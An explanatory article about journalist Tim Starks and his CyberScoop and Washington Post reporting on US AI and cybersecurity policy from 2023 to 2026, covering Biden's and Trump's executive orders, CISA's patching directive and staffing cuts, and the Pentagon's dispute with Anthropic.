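# Tim Starks's reporting on US government policy on AI and cybersecurity

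## Who Tim Starks is and what he covers

Tim Starks is an American journalist who reports on cybersecurity policy from Washington. He is a senior reporter at CyberScoop, a trade publication for people who run or protect computer systems in government and industry. He covers what the federal government does about hacking: the orders a president signs, the deadlines agencies set for fixing software, who gets which job, and how Congress reacts.

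Artificial intelligence is now a good part of that beat. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required large AI developers to share their safety tests (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024, *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*). In June 2026 President Trump signed one that only encourages developers to submit powerful new models for review. By then, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026), officials were grappling with models that could quickly find weaknesses across computer networks.

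### Career

Tim Starks has covered cybersecurity since 2003 and previously worked at The Washington Post, Politico and Congressional Quarterly, according to his biography on CyberScoop's *Tim Starks* page. Most of the dates here come from Chris Roush, who covers the news business for Talking Biz News. Starks started covering cybersecurity at CQ Roll Call in 2003, wrote Politico's Morning Cybersecurity newsletter from 2015 to 2020, and was later a senior editor at CyberScoop. He joined the Post in July 2022, wrote its newsletter The Cybersecurity 202, and took a buyout at the end of 2023, according to Roush (2023) in *Starks among those departing Washington Post*. He still appeared as the newsletter's writer on December 13, 2023, in The CyberWire's podcast episode *The United Kingdom's catastrophic ransomware attack* (2023). CyberScoop then rehired him as a senior reporter, as Roush (2024)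 reported on March 19, 2024, in *Starks rejoins CyberScoop News as senior reporter*.

In a mid-2024 interview on CyberFocus, a McCrary Institute podcast, Starks described how he settled on the cybersecurity beat. Some time between 2007 and 2009, congressional staff were promising a "comprehensive" cybersecurity bill, and he asked an aide what would be in it. The aide said the problem was that it was like trying to pass a comprehensive air bill, because the subject touches everything. Starks, who had been covering cybersecurity alongside other assignments, began to think he should cover it full-time.

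### From a daily newsletter to trade news

The Cybersecurity 202 and a CyberScoop story differ in form, which affects how much of Starks's own judgement a reader can expect. A daily policy newsletter covers several subjects in one email. One December edition of Codebook, Axios's cybersecurity newsletter, was 1,490 words long, or five and a half minutes of reading (Axios, 2023). Its lead item reviewed how security executives' jobs had changed that year and explained why it mattered. The 202 had a similar brief. Carnegie Council's *Joseph Marks*, a biography of an earlier writer of the newsletter, describes its focus as the policy and politics of cybersecurity. The 202's readers included people in politics who needed to follow cybersecurity but didn't work in it.

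A trade news story usually covers one event for readers who already know the agencies and the jargon. Starks's *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (2026) is typical. In about 400 words, it gives the news, a White House official's explanation, the rule that a nominee cannot also serve as acting director, and some background on other vacancies, with hardly any argument. It credits Axios with breaking the story.

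The October 2023 order therefore fell in his newsletter period, and nearly everything since has come in the shorter, drier form.

Most of the opinions in Starks's reporting belong to the people he quotes. His *National cyber director* (2026), for example, reports that Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, warned against overregulating AI. Reporters on this beat quote the director because he helps make policy, so Starks's choice of whom to quote isn't good evidence of his own views on AI risk.

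Starks gave several opinions in the 2024 interview. When CyberScoop asked what he wanted to cover on his return, he first said "spyware", because he could show its harm to particular people. He called Microsoft both part of the solution and "a massive part of the problem". A government review board had just published a harsh report on the company, and he rejected the suggestion that competitors on the board were behind it, since they had recused themselves. He said of his own work, "I don't want to be scaring people just to scare people." He did not take a position in the interview on the risks of AI.

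### The owner and its events

Scoop News Group owns CyberScoop, along with FedScoop, StateScoop and EdScoop, which cover technology in federal government, state government and education. The company also runs events. When it started DefenseScoop, its founder, Goldy Kamali, said it had hosted "countless events" with defense leaders and given them a platform for their stories, according to Scoop News Group. Newsroom and events staff talk to each other. Starks said in the interview that colleagues had been discussing whom to invite, and that he had pointed out how hard it was to choose speakers with an election coming in November.

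Some of his stories come from events like these, hosted by Scoop or by others. *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (2026) came from a speech by Cairncross at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, which a separate company runs. A speech gives a reporter an official's position on the record, but the official picks the subject. Scoop also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with people its reporters cover. This isn't evidence that any given story is slanted, but it is relevant when a story relies on one official's remarks.

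### The agencies and committees in his stories

Starks often covers CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. FedScoop's *Tim Starks* page collects the stories of his that the sister site also runs, and five of the top seven headlines on one version named CISA. The agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security and helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure, such as power, water, banking and hospitals. It can give orders to civilian agencies, but it relies largely on advice and good relations with the companies that run most infrastructure. Because of those relations, its absence from a White House AI task force drew attention in November 2026. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could stumble in working with infrastructure operators.

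CISA has also gone without a permanent director. Nick Andersen was acting director in June 2026. Starks reported that after the November elections Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, and that several senators placed holds to delay a confirmation vote.

The national cyber director heads a small White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity policy and strategy. Congress created the office in 2021 on the recommendation of an expert commission, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director*. Cairncross was chief counsel at the Republican National Committee before he became director, and he left the post in November 2026. Kirsten Davies, who had been the Defense Department's chief information officer, became acting director and was nominated for the permanent post within days. Jay Clayton, the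 director of national intelligence, then took over as acting director until the Senate decides on her nomination.

The first two national cyber directors had both served at the National Security Agency, the part of the Defense Department that gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps secure military and classified systems. This work lets the NSA see attackers that civilian agencies may miss. In 2024, Starks recalled that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, liked to compare Russia to a hurricane and China to climate change. Starks thought the comparison was slightly out of date because Chinese hackers had become less selective.

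The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance. It also runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws.

The main committees in Congress are the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. They oversee CISA, draft bills and call witnesses, and the Senate committee also considers nominees for CISA director and national cyber director. A committee can embarrass an agency or a company at a hearing, as the House committee did in 2024 when it questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. But changing the law requires both chambers to agree, and normally the president's signature. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so they will take over the chairmanships in January 2027.

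### What each kind of instrument can compel

Much of the AI policy that Starks covers comes in executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to federal agencies. The October 2023 order opened with the usual statement that the president acts by authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" (CNAS, *NOTEWORTHY*, 2023). An order cannot create new powers, so it can put duties on a private company only where the Constitution or a statute already lets the president do so. A later president can also revoke an order without Congress's approval, which explains an early 2025 headline on CyberScoop's *Tim Starks* page: "Biden cyber executive order gets mostly plaudits, but its fate is uncertain."

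In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, pointed out that existing legal definitions stayed the same. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". In recent official documents, the two terms refer to the same technology.

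A binding operational directive is narrower. CISA issues it, and federal civilian agencies have to follow it. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's alert on the directive of June 10, 2026, explains that it does not apply to contractors, although CISA told agencies to review their contracts with firms that run or support their systems. CISA can only encourage other companies to follow it. Although directives are binding, one from 2021 set patching deadlines without penalizing agencies that missed them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

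KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) describes NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing the security risks of AI, as a voluntary framework. Voluntary guidance can still matter, because companies adopt it to show customers that they are careful, and an agency or a contract can later make it a requirement.

A statute is the strongest of these instruments. Congress can use one to put duties on private companies, attach penalties, pay for enforcement or set up an office. A president cannot repeal it by order. Congress created the national cyber director's office by statute, so a president could leave the post empty but would need Congress to abolish the office.

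### The three questions inside "AI and cybersecurity"

The phrase "AI and cybersecurity" covers three problems, and officials often move between them in a single speech. NIST separated them in the draft profile it released in December 2025, after a year of work that involved more than 6,500 people.

One problem is attackers who use AI. A criminal might use a model to work backwards from a newly released patch to the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

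Starks also covers how defenders can use AI. In *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (2026), Cairncross described a government effort to use AI to protect systems such as power and water.

The remaining problem is protecting AI systems themselves. An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from without touching the computer it runs on, a technique known as data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft that defines terms for attacks on AI and the defenses against them, covers this technique. A power company might use AI to balance the load on its grid, an example from the profile that Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* cites. If someone poisoned that system's data, it could make bad decisions while every machine appeared to be working normally.

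The problems overlap because an AI tool that defends a network also needs protection. Cairncross promoted AI as a defense for infrastructure, but he also urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents working inside it. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the profile, expects every organization to have to deal with all three problems eventually.

### How people find, report and patch a vulnerability

Much of the policy argument is about how quickly people can fix software. A vulnerability often begins as a programmer's mistake that nobody notices. Someone eventually finds it by reading the code, by feeding the program strange inputs until it fails or, increasingly, by using an AI model. Cairncross argued at the Billington summit that AI was exposing long-standing flaws rather than creating new ones.

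A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the maker in private and allows time for a patch. The flaw receives a public identification number, the maker releases the patch, and the National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw so that security teams can look it up. NIST wants to rebuild the database to cope with AI-powered research, Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. An attacker who finds a flaw keeps it secret and uses it. In the 2024 interview, Starks explained that a "zero-day" attack relies on a flaw that the attackers have found or bought and that nobody has yet publicly identified.

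Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so the danger continues after its release. CISA warned in June 2026 that AI may shorten the time defenders have between a patch and an attack. Defenders were already slow to fix flaws. Since 2021 CISA has kept a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. Two CISA officials cited those figures, from the telecoms company Verizon, in a blog post that Starks quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

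That story covers the directive of June 10, which sorts flaws by four tests:

- whether the affected system is open to the public internet;
- whether an attacker can fully automate the attack;
- whether the flaw lets the attacker take control of the system;
- whether there is evidence that attackers are already using it.

If a flaw meets all four criteria, an agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies had 180 days to start meeting the new timelines. The aim is to fix a few flaws quickly and leave the rest for later. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

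Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could manage three, Nextgov reported. Tod Beardsley, who once ran the catalogue at CISA and now works at the security company runZero, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep that pace, and he expected three-day deadlines to come up often. He could be right even if CISA's 1% figure is correct, because a large agency has so many flaws that 1% of them could keep its staff busy.

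## The Biden administration's AI and cybersecurity orders, 2023 to January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. Besides cybersecurity, the order dealt with immigration, diplomacy and AI's effects on housing and education, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law noted in *Extensive Artificial Intelligence Executive Order Defines Administration's Plans*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole text and concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government." The main exception was a set of requirements for companies that build the largest models.

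### What the 2023 order required

The order based those duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring developers to report three things:

- any training of such a model, planned or under way, and how they were protecting it from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who steals them can use to run a copy) and how they were guarding them;
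- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weak points and dangerous abilities.

Commerce had to define which models companies had to report. Until it did, the order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting all the calculations used to train a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power if it was in a single data center, had fast internal connections and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

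The amount of computing used to train a model is a convenient legal test because developers can estimate it in advance, but it is a limited guide to what the model can do. The order's definition of a risky model referred to ability, and one of its examples was a model that could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Such a model, if trained with less computing, could have met the definition without reaching the interim reporting threshold.

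Brookings' *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) criticized the reporting requirement, arguing that the government would be building databases that foreign spies would want, with details of how companies protected their models and where large computing clusters were. It advised the government to assume that someone would eventually steal whatever it stored and to clarify what companies had to report, but it didn't call for dropping the requirement.

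The Department of Homeland Security was responsible for coordinating work on critical infrastructure, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *Government Agencies Take Aim at AI Risks* (2023). Agencies that oversee a sector such as energy or banking had 90 days to assess how AI might expose it to failures or attacks, and had to repeat the assessment every year. CISA coordinated these assessments. The department also had to turn NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners. Homeland Security and the Defense Department each had to run a pilot that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems.

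NIST had 270 days to extend its secure software guidance to generative AI, write guidelines for red-team testing and begin work on measuring AI's harmful abilities, including hacking. In *Cybersecurity Implications of the White House's AI Executive Order*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked officials to encourage AI's uses in security and deal with its risks "in an even-handed manner."

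### CISA's roadmap and the guidance that followed

CISA released its first AI roadmap on November 14, 2023, and connected it to the president's order in its announcement, CISA's *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The roadmap is a plan for the agency's own work and puts no duties on companies. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2023), a notice for water utilities, lists its five "lines of effort":

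1. use AI responsibly in CISA's own work;
2. assure the security of AI systems;
3. protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI;
4. work with other agencies, foreign partners and the public;
5. expand AI expertise in CISA's workforce.

The first three match the three problems that NIST distinguished two years later in its draft profile. The other two are about relationships and staff. CyberScoop published *CISA roadmap seeks to protect critical infrastructure from AI* while Starks was still at The Washington Post. The story highlighted hiring and "secure by design", the principle that manufacturers should build security into a product before selling it instead of leaving customers to add it later.

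Later that month CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre applied the same principle in their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The guidelines cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They are voluntary, but agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published the infrastructure guidelines that the order had called for. These sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI. The last category matters to a power company because a badly designed system can cause an outage without an attack.

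Officials and lawmakers differed over how new AI's security risks were. In slides from 2024, CISA called AI "powerful software" and said its security risks echoed those of traditional software. If so, the methods the agency already promoted would cover much of the work. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had told AI companies in 2023 that the technology brought concerns "distinct from traditional software vulnerabilities", such as tampering with data. Both descriptions are partly right, because a stolen password can expose an AI system like any other, but a patch won't necessarily repair a model that has learned from poisoned data.

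### Hearings and bills

*U.S. officials say AI will be a big cyberthreat* (2023), an edition of the Post's newsletter The Cybersecurity 202, featured Warner's letters in early May 2023, about six months before the order. Starks wrote the newsletter at the time, although a blog's repost of this edition has no byline. The edition's lead item reported that officials across the government were alarmed about AI but weren't sure what form the threat would take.

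Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, had just told a House Homeland Security panel that AI and China were the two "epoch-defining threats and challenges." She said governments had built nuclear weapons and had reasons not to use them, whereas companies trying to maximize profits were building AI. She also said she was not an AI expert and worried more about the lack of safeguards than about any specific threat she could predict.

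At the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, predicted that AI would help Russian hackers write convincing English in phishing emails, which trick people into clicking on malicious links. He didn't expect AI to produce "some magical technical capability" for breaking into systems in the near term, but he thought there would be a good number of real examples of misuse within a year. Starks discussed the conference that week in The CyberWire's podcast episode *Iran integrates influence and cyber operations* (2023).

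Members of Congress quoted in the newsletter had different aims. Carlos Giménez, a Florida Republican, told Easterly that the country couldn't slow AI down because its adversaries wouldn't, and that "the only defense that we're going to have against AI is AI." Warner thought some regulation was necessary. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, was introducing a bill to make political advertisers disclose AI-generated content. Her bill addressed voter deception and would have done little for network security.

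On December 12, 2023, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on CISA's role in securing AI (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence*, 2023, official transcript). Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, chaired it. The four witnesses came from the technology companies Protect AI, IBM, Hitachi Vantara and SentinelOne. The discussion covered how to bring AI into critical infrastructure safely (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's top Democrat, called the hearing one of the "most productive" of the year. On May 22, 2024, the full committee held a hearing on using AI to defend the country (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Advancing Innovation (AI)*, 2024).

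Two bills introduced that month would have given agencies specific jobs, but neither became law. Warner and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act on May 1. It would have updated the government's systems for tracking vulnerabilities to take better account of AI, and created a database where companies could voluntarily record AI security incidents, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024). The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day, and Congress Docket's *Secure A.I. Act of 2024* (2024) lists no later action. On May 10, two House Democrats, Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson, introduced a bill to set up an AI task force at CISA, according to Akin Gump's *House and Senate Lawmakers Introduce Standalone Bills*.

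### Starks reports on the second cybersecurity order

With those bills stalled, the White House took the next federal action on AI and cybersecurity. Biden had already signed a cybersecurity order in May 2021, after Russian hackers got into agencies through an infected update of SolarWinds software. That order used the government's buying power to press contractors to develop software securely.

On October 31, 2024, Starks reported in CyberScoop's *Biden administration nears completion of second cybersecurity executive order* that a follow-up order was almost ready. His sources were mostly unnamed. One said agencies had finished giving feedback and the draft was "95%" final, with a target of early December. Another called finishing it "pretty aspirational." The White House declined to comment.

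The main on-the-record evidence was a September speech by Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. She wanted the government to lead in using AI to write more secure code, find vulnerabilities, generate patches and get information from forensics and logs. One of the unnamed sources told Starks that the draft contained pilot programs "for accelerating next-gen cyber defense AI models."

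The outside experts Starks cited disagreed about whether another order was a good idea. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, saw great opportunities in AI and said agencies hadn't adopted it widely for their own security. Brandon Pugh of R Street said that whoever won the presidency that November would want to set a direction, and that a prescriptive order might conflict with it. An expert who asked not to be named doubted the value of giving agencies more tasks without guaranteed funding.

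In January 2025, CyberScoop obtained a draft of Biden's second cybersecurity executive order, and Starks described it in CyberScoop's *Second Biden cyber executive order directs agency action on fed security* days before Biden signed it. Starks counted 53 deadlines, ranging from 30 days to three years. The passages he quoted also appear in the signed order, the White House's *Executive Order 14144* (2025), except that "government funds" became "Federal Government funds." In *Biden's final order on cybersecurity represents evolution, not revolution*, written after the signing, Dempsey also counted more than 50 agency actions, with the same range of deadlines.

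### How the early reports compare with the signed order

Biden signed the order on January 16, more than a month after the target date. Section 6 contains its AI provisions, some of which Starks's two advance stories covered better than others.

| Provision in the signed order | October story | January story on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot that uses AI to defend critical infrastructure in the energy sector | Pilot programs for AI in cyber defense, with no sector or department named | A pilot by the Energy and Defense departments for critical infrastructure in general |
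| A Defense Department program to use advanced AI models for cyber defense | Fits the same description of pilots | No mention |
| Priority funding for large, labeled datasets for cyber defense research | No mention | No mention |
| Research on AI-assisted defense, AI-written code, secure AI design and incidents involving AI systems | A partial overlap with Neuberger's remark about secure code | No mention |
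| AI vulnerabilities added to agencies' existing processes for handling flaws | No mention | No mention |

The October story was broadly right. Under the order, the energy pilot could include finding vulnerabilities, managing patches automatically and spotting malicious activity, which is close to Neuberger's list. The source's phrase about advanced defensive models also fits the Defense Department program, although that is a "program" in the order, where "pilot" refers only to the energy work.

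The order matches Neuberger's point about code less closely. She had talked about using AI to write more secure code, but the order directed agencies to prioritize research into the security of AI coding tools and the code they produce, treating AI as a possible source of new flaws.

Both advance stories mostly left out the protection of AI systems themselves. The January story began by mentioning security risks in AI, but its only AI example was the infrastructure pilot. The last provision in the table required the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence to include AI in their usual work on vulnerabilities, track incidents, and share technical signs of break-ins to AI systems. This resembles part of Warner's stalled bill, except that it applied inside the government and created no database for companies.

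These gaps are understandable in short news stories about an order that covered topics from email to satellites. The October story was also right about much of the order outside AI, including cloud security, federal logins, internet routing and quantum-resistant encryption. It didn't mention CISA's access to other agencies' security data, which Federal News Network reported was the part of the draft that most concerned some federal executives. Starks included the access plan in January and noted that some officials had complained about it. The signed order kept the plan but required CISA to notify agencies before directly entering their monitoring tools.

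None of the AI work was due before Biden left office. The research, dataset and vulnerability tasks were due within 150 days, by mid-June 2025, and the Defense Department program by October. The energy pilot would start even later, within 180 days of the end of that year's AI Cyber Challenge, a Defense Department contest to build systems that find and fix software flaws. In practice Biden was leaving the next administration to launch these efforts, though the White House's summary, *New Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), described the order as launching them.

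### Praise, and doubts about what would last

Starks took up that problem in *Biden cyber executive order gets mostly plaudits, but its fate is uncertain*, for CyberScoop. The headline fairly summarizes the views of the people he quoted, but some of them had reasons to favor the order. Chris Inglis, who praised its "positive audacity", had been Biden's national cyber director. Carole House worked at Biden's National Security Council, and Thompson was the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. Support from industry and civil liberties groups is more informative. The Information Technology Industry Council backed faster use of AI for security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology liked the protections for sensitive data.

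Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House committee, objected to "cumbersome requirements in the final days" of an administration and said the White House hadn't properly consulted industry. House said officials had talked with cloud providers and other companies. She didn't answer a question about what the White House had discussed with Trump's team, and the transition team didn't respond to Starks.

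Brandon Wales, who had held senior jobs at CISA under both presidents, expected the new administration to look carefully at the cybersecurity order before deciding what to keep. He thought the sections on better technology, internet routing and CISA's threat hunting had the most potential, and he didn't include AI. Amit Elazari, who runs the policy company OpenPolicy, hoped the order would get more bipartisan support than the 2023 AI order had.

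She was right that the two orders would fare differently. Trump revoked the AI order but amended the cybersecurity order in June 2025. The revocation is recorded in an editor's note to Bowen (2023), *Biden's "Sweeping" AI Executive Order is Here. Is the Cybersecurity Industry Ready?*, and the amendment in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

Bob Kolasky, who once ran the Department of Homeland Security's National Risk Management Center, told Starks that work on an order can stall even while the order remains in effect. Career officials can't choose which presidential instructions to follow, he said, but when new leaders arrive, staff first ask how much priority to give the work and have to put it on hold until they get an answer.

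## The Trump administration's change of course, January 2025 to May 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting requirements for developers of the largest models. In an order three days later, he told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new goal of American dominance in AI. He left Biden's days-old cybersecurity order in force for the time being.

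### What the June 2025 amendment removed

Trump amended the cybersecurity order on June 6, 2025, nine days before several of its AI tasks were due. Executive Order 14306 replaced the AI section with a shorter one that kept two of the tasks and gave agencies until November 1 to do them. Defense, homeland security and intelligence officials still had to include AI in their usual work on vulnerabilities. Agencies that fund research still had to open their existing cyber defense datasets to academics, but they no longer had to prioritize funding new ones. Trump dropped the energy-sector pilot, the Defense Department's program and the list of research priorities.

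The June order therefore dropped the pilots featured in Starks's advance stories but kept the vulnerability task those stories had left out. The White House fact sheet presented the change as a move away from censorship and toward managing vulnerabilities, although nothing in the AI section of Biden's order concerned censorship. The law firm Goodwin later described the June order as "emphasizing acceleration in AI and cybersecurity policy." That description is hard to reconcile with the order's AI section, which gave agencies less to do than before.

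### The Action Plan and the March 2026 strategy

The administration released its main AI document of 2025, the AI Action Plan, on July 23. Most of the plan's recommendations to agencies are about building and adopting AI faster. Its short cybersecurity sections propose a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies and agencies would share information about AI threats, and call for adding AI systems to CISA's guides for responding to break-ins. The plan also recommends that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most capable models for national security risks, including hacking. It keeps the phrase "secure by design", which CISA had promoted under Biden.

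In CyberScoop's *US wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards* (2026), Starks reported that Alexandra Seymour, a senior official in the national cyber director's office, had told a Washington policy forum that the administration would be "undertaking diplomacy efforts to promote American AI cybersecurity standards and norms." He pointed out that this only partly reflected the Action Plan, in which the administration had promised to argue abroad for AI governance that reflects American values but had not explicitly mentioned promoting cybersecurity standards. He added that some of this work had already appeared in internationally oriented guides released the previous May and December, and that other countries were trying to influence the same standards. The remarks he quoted include no mention of a particular standard, so it is hard to tell how much was new.

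In June 2026 a State Department official took what sounds like the opposite position, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the administration wants other countries to adopt American practice without negotiating a common standard with them.

Seymour had also said that AI would help defend federal networks, one pillar of a national cybersecurity strategy still in preparation. The administration released that strategy, the Cyber Strategy for America, in March 2026, the same month as its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Goodwin called both "high-level." The strategy has six pillars, including "common sense" regulation, critical infrastructure and shaping how adversaries behave. It commits the government to securing the technology that AI depends on, including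 data centers, and to using AI agents in both defensive and offensive operations. The AI framework mostly covers other subjects, such as child safety, copyright and free speech. In it, the administration asks Congress to override state AI laws and to fund efforts by national security agencies to better understand the risks of frontier models.

Neither document puts new security duties on AI developers. Goodwin's lawyers read them as the government stepping back from detailed rules and leaving companies to identify and manage the risks. The lawyers also found little detail on one of the strategy's bolder ideas, giving companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks." Cairncross later said he wanted companies to report what they saw so the government could respond, not to go on the offensive themselves, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The 2015 law that protects companies when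 they share such information had repeatedly lapsed, and Congress had renewed it only for short periods.

### CISA's growing workload and shrinking staff

In September 2025 Starks's CyberScoop article *AI can help track an ever-growing body of vulnerabilities, CISA official says* (2025) reported that AI might help organizations keep up with newly published software flaws. CISA sponsors the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives these flaws public identification numbers. Butera said the program had published 40,000 flaws the year before, or about 110 a day. Organizations have to work out which of them affect their own systems, and Butera thought AI could "maybe" help automate the job. Earlier in 2025 CISA had narrowly avoided a lapse in a key contract for running the program.

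The remarks came from an event that Scoop News Group, CyberScoop's owner, produced for the contractor GDIT, as Starks disclosed in the story. He also noted that the speakers discussed how AI could help defenders rather than fears about how it might help hackers. A CIA official was "quite bullish" on AI, a GDIT vice president praised its ability to sift through data, and a State Department official suggested treating it as a "virtual assistant" while people made the final decisions. The story is a useful record of what officials hoped for seven months before Mythos. By April 2026, another CISA official, Lindsey Cerkovnik, wanted companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be better represented in the CVE program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

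CISA lost staff throughout this period. On January 21, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee questioned its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, and Starks covered the hearing in CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026). Thompson produced a chart showing that the staff had fallen from 3,387 before Trump's inauguration to 2,389 by mid-December, a loss of 998 people, or 29%. Most of them had left by May 2025, when the agency had 2,540 staff, according to MeriTalk.

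Gottumukkala gave similar totals but also told the committee that attrition had been 7.5% the previous year, lower than at most agencies. Starks reported both figures without explaining the gap, though the 7.5% figure may leave out people who took buyouts. Gottumukkala wouldn't say whether CISA had studied how many people it needed. "We have the staff that we need," he said, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

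Both parties asked hard questions, though Starks wrote that Democrats "exhibited deeper worries." James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said employees had been "bullied into quitting." Garbarino, who now chaired the full committee, supported the administration's goals but said that cyber defense needed continuity and clear leadership. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chaired the cybersecurity subcommittee, praised CISA for "doing more with less." Starks did not mention AI in the story, but the staffing dispute became an argument about AI within three months.

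In April Gottumukkala's successor, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that resources were "more limited than I would like." In May Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that Trump's budget proposed cutting up to another $707 million and 766 jobs. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Some experts doubted that the agency had been good at protecting infrastructure even before the cuts. Andersen had told employees that it planned to hire more than 300 people. One of Starks's CyberScoop headlines that year gave the verdict across parties and industry as "CISA is in trouble." The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* reported that in August Thompson and other Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to examine the effects of the cuts.

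### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A separate dispute affected which agencies could use the strongest hacking model of the spring. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and during negotiations it asked that the military not use Claude, its family of models, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the company said that frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that using them that way would endanger troops and civilians. It also said that such surveillance violated Americans' fundamental rights.

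The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that the government refused to accept any restrictions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explained that the government later argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. These arguments are independent, since a general might accept Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and still worry about relying on software that its maker could change.

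On February 27, 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the company was a supply-chain risk. He went further than removing its products from military systems, saying that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic at all. The department used two different laws for the designation, so Anthropic brought two lawsuits on March 9, and they ended differently:

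- In California, a federal judge temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's directive on March 26. On August 27 the judge struck down that designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors for good, finding that the department had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process as well as the law on how agencies make decisions.
- In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

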